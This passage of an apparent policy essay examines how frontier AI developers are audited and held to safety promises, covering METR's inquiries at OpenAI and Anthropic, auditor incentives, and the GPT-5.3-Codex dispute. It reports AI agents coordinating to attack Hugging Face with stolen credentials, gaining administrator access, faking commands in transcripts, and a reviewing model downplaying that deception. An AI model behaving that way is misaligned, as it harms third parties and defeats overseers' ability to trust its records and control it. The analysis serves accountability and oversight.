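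METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free credits for using the model, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The Next Web observed that OpenAI was the funder, the subject and the supplier of the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. It produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set that OpenAI supplied, and an unreleased internal model produced the rest.

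METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web.

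OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The questions covered how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, which excluded a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR could not query the internal model or search OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask the company for data.

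METR tested whether the data was complete. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. Without this test, readers would have had only OpenAI's word that it had handed over the important transcripts. A weakness of the test is that OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

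The $400,000 in credits probably gave OpenAI less influence over METR than its control over access did. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it might have been able to buy the credits itself. Only OpenAI could let METR into the building, supply the transcripts, or switch off the filters that at first blocked Sol from analysing hacking. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

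A reader can reasonably accept that the agents communicated, cooperated and attacked Hugging Face, because METR found these events in both the messages and the transcripts. METR's failure to find more serious tampering is weaker evidence that none occurred. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked. METR found only small, obvious fakes, but subtle ones would have been harder for Sol or the investigators to notice. The inquiry is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate, because METR did not examine them.

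### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

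METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR was very uncertain about both figures, and would not have been surprised if the true rate of improvement were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

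Readers cannot see most of the reasons for this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors would be interested in how a company trains better models faster. But the redactions also meant that the company being assessed decided which evidence the public could examine.

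METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the public evidence is only part of the case. On Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can adopt METR's estimate of about two if they trust METR. Otherwise, they can still conclude that progress probably sped up, but they have much less reason to choose two over 1.4.

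Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regretted that parts of the report were redacted, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. He suggested that Congress ask for the full report. More people could then read the evidence without competitors seeing it, provided that Congress kept it secret.

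METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what private access can add. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also thought the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

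The figure was 1.97, so Anthropic's statement was literally true, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how close the figure was to the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader may therefore conclude that the August report sounded more reassuring than its private evidence justified. That would not mean that Anthropic lied or that its models were unsafe.

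METR (2026) had already reached an unfavourable verdict in May, finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR access again, so a company can evidently tolerate criticism from an auditor that depends on it for access. But companies willing to invite METR may be unusually tolerant, and a developer with something serious to hide could choose not to invite any auditor.

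### What happens when the client chooses and pays

Commercial auditors have a further problem, because clients can replace them. Suppose an auditor has n clients that are equally valuable, and that any client it criticises will leave. A truthful unfavourable report costs it one client. A false favourable report costs nothing unless someone exposes it, in which case all n clients leave. If the probability of exposure is p, the false report costs pn clients on average, so honesty pays only when

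p ≥ 1/n

An auditor with 20 clients stays honest if the chance of exposure is at least 5 percent, but an auditor with two clients stays honest only if the chance is at least 50 percent. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them will have few clients and a lot to lose from offending one. If a criticised client leaves only with probability r, the condition becomes p ≥ r/n, where p is the chance of exposure and n is the number of clients. Auditors are therefore more likely to stay honest if exposure is more likely or if clients find it harder to drop an auditor that criticises them.

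The strongest experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In a two-year trial there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

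In the other group, the experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then remeasured a random sample of the same pollutants to check whether the auditors' readings were plausible. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59 percent did. Out of 100 plants, 93 would have received a clean report, and at least 52 of those would have been over the limit. The audits were almost worthless as evidence of compliance, because a clean report should have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of a violation from 59 percent to 56 percent at best.

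The reforms made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. A cut of that size would reduce the 52 false reports to about 10. If plants polluted as before, only about one clean report in five would then be wrong. Plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people.

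The trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt the findings. However, the plants in the reformed group received all the changes together, so the results do not show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat checks. It is also easier to measure smoke from a chimney twice than to reconstruct what an AI model did last month. Finally, the regulator in the trial could punish polluters, whereas a more truthful report about an AI developer might not improve its behaviour if nobody reacts to it.

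### Remedies and their problems

Assigning auditors stops developers from rewarding a lenient one with another contract. Companies will object that they have to reveal secrets to an auditor they didn't choose, and that random assignment may send them someone incompetent. Both objections are serious while so few people can audit frontier AI. It would help to draw auditors from a short list of qualified candidates and let each company reject one for a stated conflict of interest. Whoever compiles the list would have considerable power, and would need rules for adding and removing names.

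Pooled fees prevent a developer from threatening to withhold payment. They achieve little if the developer can still choose its auditor, because the auditor will want to be chosen again. They also leave auditors dependent on the industry as a whole, since developers could jointly cut the budget after a year of critical audits. Fixing contributions several years ahead would reduce this risk. A fixed fee also tempts auditors to do as little work as possible.

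Repeat checks can reduce that temptation, but they have to be frequent and reliable. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and detects a false report half the time, the chance of exposure is only 10 percent. That is enough to keep an auditor with ten equally valuable clients honest, but not one with six. Repeat checks would also give more people access to secrets, and two honest auditors might disagree about whether a safeguard was "adequate". The second team should therefore concentrate on facts, such as the date monitoring began, and use saved logs whose hashes the company published at the time.

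Governments can also license auditors, as California plans to do with the independent verification organisations in SB 813. Supporters want to combine public authority with private expertise. A government may struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, but it can set standards for private auditors who do and remove those who perform badly. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation together with an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. An auditor that could lose its licence also has more to lose from being exposed, as the condition above assumes.

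The argument against relying on licences is that a licence shows only that an auditor was qualified, not that it did a good job for a particular client. If developers choose among licensed auditors, the auditors can still compete by being lenient. Under SB 813, the assessed company may still pay its verifier, and even if the fee doesn't depend on this year's result, the verifier will hope to be chosen again next year. A government may also hesitate to remove a bad auditor if there are only three or four. Expensive requirements could also exclude smaller auditors and developers. Desai raises this problem for developers, but also thinks assessors need minimum qualifications.

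Licensing auditors is useful for building a list from which someone other than the company assigns them. Without assignment or repeat checks, licensing leaves the main conflict of interest in place.

Insurers have a different motive, because they pay for accidents and so want to know whether the safeguards work. Desai describes an early step in this direction. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, now offer a joint package that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

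But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. If a policy pays at most $100 million and an accident causes $1 billion in damage, the insurer bears a tenth of the loss. It may bear nothing if the policy excludes AI or the victims cannot prove who harmed them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers it. Even then, insurance would create better incentives to prevent common, moderate accidents than to prevent a catastrophe whose damage exceeds the insurer's entire capital.

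### Applying this to the White House accord

The six signatories of the accord have to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026. According to Desai, the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, ask it to audit two of them and keep the favourable report private.

Three weeks is too short to set up random assignment but long enough to write a decent contract. The board committee that the accord requires could appoint the auditor, so that the managers responsible for the controls don't choose who judges them. The contract could last one year, without renewal, and bar the auditor from other paid work for the company during that year and the next two. This would bring r, the chance that the auditor loses future business with that client by criticizing it, close to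 zero, but each new auditor would have to spend weeks learning how the company works.

The contract should also let the auditor choose its own sample of logs and interview any employee. It should let the company redact only details that would help attackers or competitors, and the auditor should describe every important redaction, as METR did at Anthropic. The company could publish these terms on the day it names the auditor, before anyone knows the result.

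For the second year, the companies could create a shared pool and draw auditors by lot. The obvious candidate to run the draw is the administration's AI task force, which, as Stan reports, is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Auditors would then depend less on the companies but more on an administration that negotiated the accord and would like it to look successful. A public draw from a list kept by an independent accreditation body would be better, but nobody has yet created one for frontier AI.

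Prior relationships between auditors and companies would complicate the draw. METR has already worked with four of the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) and has received access and free model use from AI companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people who know how to do the work. It makes more sense to disclose the ties and, each year after the first reports are finished, have a second team recheck one of the six audits picked at random.

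### A checklist for reading an audit report

1. Write down the exact question the auditor answered, and compare it with the promise you care about. A report on how agents behaved cannot show that the company's safeguards work.
2. Check the dates and the model version. If the company has since changed the model or the safeguard, treat the finding as out of date until someone repeats the test.
3. Find out who selected the evidence. An auditor that searched the company's systems deserves more trust than one that received a folder. If it received a folder, look for a test of completeness, such as METR's search for the authors of 100 random messages.
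4. Look for every benefit the auditor received, including free computing, consulting work and the prospect of another contract. Ask also what access it would lose by offending the company.
5. Read the statement on redactions. If there is none, you cannot tell whether the company removed the evidence that mattered most.
6. See who did the reading. If an AI model did it, note which company made the model, whether it was involved in the events, and how much of its work people checked.
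7. Separate "we found that monitoring was on" from "we found no evidence that monitoring was off". An auditor can write the second sentence after looking at very little.
8. Look up the auditor's earlier reports. If it has never published an unfavourable finding about a paying client, give its favourable ones little weight.
9. Ask whether the company could have fooled the auditor if it had tried. At AAL-1 it could, so a clean report mainly helps to rule out honest mistakes.

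## Deciding whether a rule was broken when nobody can rule on it

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's monitoring started nine days late, and the developer replies that its promise allowed a reasonable time for setting up. Without a court to settle this, each customer, insurer and business partner has to decide whether nine days was a breach, and those who think it was may find that nobody else agrees. Punishment by many separate parties works only if enough of them condemn the same conduct at about the same time.

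### Why a shared verdict matters

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this problem in *What Is Law?* (2012). A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, and there are no courts or police. The threat of losing both buyers for a while deters the seller from cheating, but the threat of losing one does not. Each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating. A buyer who boycotts the seller takes a loss, and boycotting alone changes nothing.

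The buyers can deter the seller if an institution publicly classifies conduct as acceptable or wrongful and both buyers boycott the seller whenever the institution calls its conduct wrongful. The institution doesn't need the power to punish anyone. The buyers don't have to agree with every classification, as long as each does better under the common scheme than with no joint punishment.

For example, suppose a developer will restore a safeguard only if all ten of its large customers leave. Each customer loses 1 unit of value by leaving and gains 3 if the safeguard is restored, so it should leave only if it sees more than a one in three chance that the other nine will leave too. If each of the nine independently has an 80 percent chance of reading the promise the same way, the chance that they all leave is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent, so even a customer certain that the developer broke its promise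 will stay. If a published finding raises the 80 percent to 98 percent, the chance that all nine leave rises to about 83 percent. Real boycotts rarely need everyone to join, but each customer still has to predict what the others will conclude.

Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain why legal systems tend to have certain properties. A report by a watchdog such as The Midas Project has some of them:

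- People must be able to learn the classification and expect others to know it too. The Midas Project publishes its reports, but a customer cannot tell how many other customers have read them.
- One source should have the last word when classifications conflict. The Midas Project is one voice among several trackers, outside experts and the company itself.
- The principles should be general and stable, so that people can predict how they apply to new conduct. A report on one release helps with the next only if the watchdog explains the principle it used.
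- The reasoning should be impersonal. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter conduct, which gives a company's friends an easy reason to dismiss its conclusions.
- The process should be open to facts and arguments from everyone it affects, because people will support a common scheme only if they expect it to hear their own cases. The Midas Project asks companies for comment but cannot make them produce evidence.

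A watchdog's report is therefore closer to a reasoned accusation than a verdict. That may be enough when anyone can check the breach, as with xAI's published honesty threshold, but it was not enough in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests.

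OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a High rating in cybersecurity creates, among other duties, a duty to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its users or sabotaging research. If such a model is also good at hacking, it might disable the software that monitors it.

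The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework by not putting these safeguards in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. In the system card, OpenAI had already admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning.

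Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous, and that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

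The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This secrecy can protect both an investigation and an innocent company, but it also meant that customers could not know whether to wait for an official finding.

#### How each reading fits the text

The framework sets out its cybersecurity rules in a table with separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. According to the risk column, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI interprets the safeguards as having the same condition, although the safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

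A second table also supports OpenAI's reading. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response to long-range autonomy in any model rated High. This entry would seem partly redundant if every model rated High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards anyway. But the entry still has a purpose on the critics' reading, because it extends the duty to models rated High in biology or AI self-improvement.

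The critics' best evidence is in an appendix, which lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. The first is that the model lacks autonomous capability, with autonomy evaluations as the suggested proof. If a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, it would be odd if it also exempted a model from it. At least one outsider read the clause the way the critics do before anyone had a stake in the argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from April 2025, says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

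The critics' reading fits the text better, but on either reading OpenAI could do without further safeguards if the model really lacked autonomy. The main difference is that on OpenAI's reading, the duty to add safeguards begins only once there is evidence of autonomy, while on the critics' reading it applies until OpenAI shows that the model has none.

That difference matters because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. The published evidence is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. It solved 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, while its predecessor solved eight, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still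 making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

#### What evidence would decide it

Even if the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI may still have complied. It conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterward, would not be adequate for a safeguards report. But another of the five claims, such as limits on what the model could access, might have been enough.

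The best evidence would be the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI commits in the framework to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. If records from 2025 show staff already applying the autonomy condition, OpenAI's account of what it meant becomes much more credible. If the condition first appears shortly before the launch, after staff had noticed that the monitoring fell short, it looks more like an excuse. An investigator would also want the proxy test scores, any pass marks staff had set beforehand, and the number of employees using the model, since the clause covers only "large-scale" internal use.

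OpenAI holds all of this. The public evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI more likely than not departed from its framework, but does not show that the company did so knowingly.

#### What has happened since

Later events left the question open and raised doubts about which document the law covered. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes as the policy that SB 53 requires. Fortune had described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February, but in July it called the same framework voluntary. If SB 53 did not cover the Preparedness Framework in February, OpenAI may have broken a promise without breaking the law. An official registry would have shown which document the law covered.

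The attack on Hugging Face in July revived the complaint. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's models clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had long-range autonomy. But OpenAI's narrower reading does little to help its case on the models that attacked Hugging Face, because their behaviour seems to meet the extra condition in that reading.

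The attack also started a new argument over wording. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the models in the attack. But he noted that one version of the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the agents had shown that. An alternative threshold in the framework omits those words but requires "novel strategies" against "hardened targets", which people could also dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating and pointed to a review overseen by a board committee.

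OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later acknowledged that a model could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as external deployment. This is close to the critics' original concern, but it doesn't show what OpenAI meant in 2025.

In September The Midas Project alleged at least three more violations of SB 53. According to Forlini, OpenAI's new governance framework promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and explained that the new framework describes how its existing practices fit the regulations. This accusation is easier to assess than the one in February because anyone can check whether the tiers appear in the cards. OpenAI may still have assigned tiers privately, in which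 case the dispute would be about what it had to publish.

Two lawsuits followed in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asking a California court to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

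The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. But the state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and the complaint's introduction concerns the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. A court could therefore decide the case without interpreting the clause about GPT-5.3-Codex. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on that clause.

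### Substitutes for a ruling

Five arrangements could have produced an answer sooner.

| Substitute | Access to OpenAI's records | Who could block it | What it could have settled in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Full | The board | Whether staff applied the autonomy condition before the launch |
| Peer panel | Whatever OpenAI shared | OpenAI | Whether the proxy tests were good enough |
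| Arbitration agreed in advance | As the agreement provides | Neither side, after signing | What the clause meant and whether OpenAI broke it |
| Expert opinion without force | Usually none | Nobody, if public documents are enough | What the clause meant |
| Doubt counts against whoever holds the evidence | None needed | Anyone who refuses to accept the rule | Who had to prove the presence or absence of autonomy |

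A board committee is the quickest way to get at the facts. Under the OpenAI framework, the company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But directors have a duty to the company they would be judging, and the framework doesn't require them to publish what they find. Outsiders should give a committee's finding more weight if it goes against the company or comes with the underlying records.

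Specialists from other developers would know whether a proxy test was any good, but they would also have reasons to be unfair. They might want to delay a competitor's model, or excuse a breach in the hope of similar treatment later. A peer panel is safer if most of its members work outside the industry and it answers only technical questions.

Experts can give opinions at little cost and without anyone's permission. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a safety researcher, both concluded that OpenAI's wording was not ambiguous. Their agreement is useful evidence of how informed readers understand the text. But they volunteered their views, and no customer or developer had agreed to follow those views. An opinion would carry more weight if the company and its critic chose the expert and wrote the question together.

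#### Counting doubt against the company

Courts sometimes resolve doubt against one party. Many read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, and many let a judge or jury infer that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt that party's case. Both principles would count against OpenAI in the February dispute, since it wrote the clause and holds the records.

The argument for resolving doubt against the developer is that it gives the developer a reason to build good tests and write clearly. If doubt always favours the developer, it gains by writing vaguely, and if it never builds a good autonomy test, none of its models will ever officially count as autonomous.

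The main objection is that the rule can penalize companies for being honest. Much of the case against OpenAI comes from its own system card, where it admitted that its wording was ambiguous, its autonomy tests were weak and its monitoring was insufficient for a safeguards report. A company that expects critics to use each admission against it may publish less next time. Some facts are also impossible to prove, and some records contain real secrets.

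A narrower rule avoids most of this harm. Doubt should count against a company only if someone has asked for a specific record, the company promised to keep that record or easily could have, and the company has refused to show it in confidence to a reader both sides trust. A voluntary admission should never by itself shift the burden of proof. In the February dispute, doubt would count against OpenAI only if it withheld its reviewers' notes, not because it wrote candidly about its tests.

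### What happened when the WTO lost its appeal court

Arbitration works best when the parties agree to it before they know who will need it. The World Trade Organization, which administers the main trade rules between countries, shows what can happen otherwise. Its panels rule on trade disputes, and for many years the losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new members. From 11 December 2019, the body had fewer than the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

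Governments could still appeal after the shutdown. Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government that lost could keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. The United States did this a week after the shutdown in a dispute with India over steel duties. By the end of 2024, about 30 appeals were waiting, roughly 20 of them filed after the shutdown.

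In April 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and other members set up an interim arrangement, promising to take appeals against each other to arbitrators. By July 2025 it had produced two awards. The first, in December 2022, was about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and the second was about Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The EU and Turkey had used the same procedure in 2022 under a separate agreement.

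The arrangement has produced only three awards, against some 20 blocked rulings, but that comparison understates its effect, because members that have given up the option of blocking a ruling may simply accept it. In 2023, for instance, China let a panel report in Japan's favour over stainless steel duties take effect without an appeal. But the arrangement binds only the members that join, and the United States has not joined.

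A developer could copy the useful part by making a standing offer in its safety framework to arbitrate complaints from any of several named organisations. The arbitrator would come from a published list and could read the company's records in confidence. To prevent the WTO's problem, the first finding should stand unless a second arbitrator overturns it within, say, 60 days. If nobody is available to hear the appeal, the finding takes effect. Companies would worry about getting many weak complaints, so an organisation that loses could have to wait a year before bringing another.

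### How much proof a finding needs

A volunteer group, a trade association or a large customer may still have to decide by itself whether a company broke a rule. Before it looks at the evidence, it should decide how sure it needs to be, or it will be tempted to accept weaker evidence against companies it dislikes.

American courts mostly use three standards of proof. The lowest requires that a claim be more likely true than not, or above 50 percent probability. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, and people often put it at around 75 percent, though courts rarely give a number. The highest is proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is used in criminal cases.

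The choice should depend on the harm from each kind of mistake. If a false finding does harm F and missing a real breach does harm M, a finding does less expected harm than silence when the probability of a breach is above

F / (F + M)

If a false finding is three times as harmful as a missed breach, the threshold for finding a breach is 75 percent. Suppose a group initially sees a 20 percent chance that a developer skipped its monitoring. It then learns that a promised statement is missing, which it considers nine times as likely if the monitoring was off as if it was on. The odds that the developer skipped its monitoring rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69 percent. The group can say the developer probably broke its promise, but the probability is below the 75 percent needed for a finding.

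A group can ask a public question on weak evidence, report a probable breach when the evidence meets the lowest standard of proof, and recommend that customers leave the company only when the evidence is clear and convincing. The recommendation needs the stricter test because false alarms weaken the rule as well as hurting the company.

### A procedure for people without authority

A group without official power can earn trust only by how it reaches its findings. It first writes to the company with the exact promise, a saved copy of the version in force, the conduct it is asking about and the evidence so far. It also discloses its funding and any campaign it is running against the company. The people who brought the complaint should not decide it, so the group asks three others to do so, at least one of whom has defended the industry.

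The company then gets a right of reply. Fourteen days is reasonable for a question about wording, with more time if staff have to search logs. The company can answer publicly or show sensitive records to one person whom both sides accept. If the company doesn't reply, the group proceeds and records the silence but does not treat silence alone as proof.

The group should print the reply where readers will see it. Fortune's February story included OpenAI's denial, but on the day of publication the magazine moved it higher and changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation. People who read only the first version may have missed the denial.

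The published finding states the standard of proof, the reasons, the best argument on the other side and any dissent. A finding in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might read:

On the public evidence, it is more likely than not that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex and that OpenAI did not have adequate ones. The strongest contrary evidence is the framework's description of the risk, which mentions long-range autonomy. Records showing that reviewers treated long-range autonomy as a condition before the launch could reverse this finding. The finding does not address whether OpenAI acted knowingly or broke SB 53.

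Finally, the group needs a way to correct its findings. Anyone with new evidence should be able to ask the group to reopen a case, and the group should answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days. If the group changes its mind, it should mark the old finding as withdrawn and write to every customer, insurer or journalist who it knows relied on that finding.

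## Attaching consequences without a power to punish

A volunteer group can publish a finding that a developer broke its promise, but it cannot fine anyone. The developer can still lose from the breach if customers leave, suppliers refuse to deal with it, or an attorney general sues. In the earlier example, a developer that skipped its monitoring gained 10 and, with a 30 percent chance of getting caught, expected to lose only 8.1. Any consequence that adds 1.9 to the expected loss would make it equal to the gain.

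The consequence also has to affect whoever decides to skip the safeguard. A fine that shareholders pay three years later may matter little to a manager who has to launch a model next month.

### Reputation

Customers can move quickly when a dispute is easy to follow. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Many people announced that they were leaving ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. No comparable movement of customers followed two events that month that concerned safety promises. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, and Claude climbed the chart even though Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

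Investors can influence executives more directly, because executives own shares and need capital to train the next model. OpenAI's value roughly shows how investors have reacted. In October 2025 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26 percent was worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In September 2026, after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the attack on Hugging Face, the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion. That figure may rest on a valuation from before the attack, and a fast-growing company can gain value even if it loses some trust. But there is no sign that investors punished OpenAI for the alleged breach in February.

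Their reactions will be easier to see once the shares trade publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for stock market listings in June 2026 (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). Days later, Stan (2026) wrote in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. News like that can move a listed company's share price within minutes.

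Staff have reacted most visibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

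The companies made changes that autumn. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its nonprofit board. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as closer to public relations than to good governance. Nobody can tell how much the changes were due to staff discontent and how much to the Hugging Face attack. Coxon and Robinson also objected to the companies' general conduct, so their departures are weak evidence of what staff would do over one broken promise.

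When staff resign over safety, a company often loses the people who would have reported the next breach. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, nonetheless urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He may be right if the companies can't replace them. Staff who want to change a particular decision would do better to announce in advance what would make them stop work, because resignations usually come after a release that such a threat could have prevented.

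### Exclusion

In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro examined legal systems that do not rely on police to enforce their rules. Many of these systems instead deny offenders the benefits of cooperation, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. The medieval Church, for example, could excommunicate people who defied canon law, cutting them off from the sacraments and much of ordinary social life. Hathaway and Shapiro use such cases to answer critics who think international law isn't really law because no police force enforces it.

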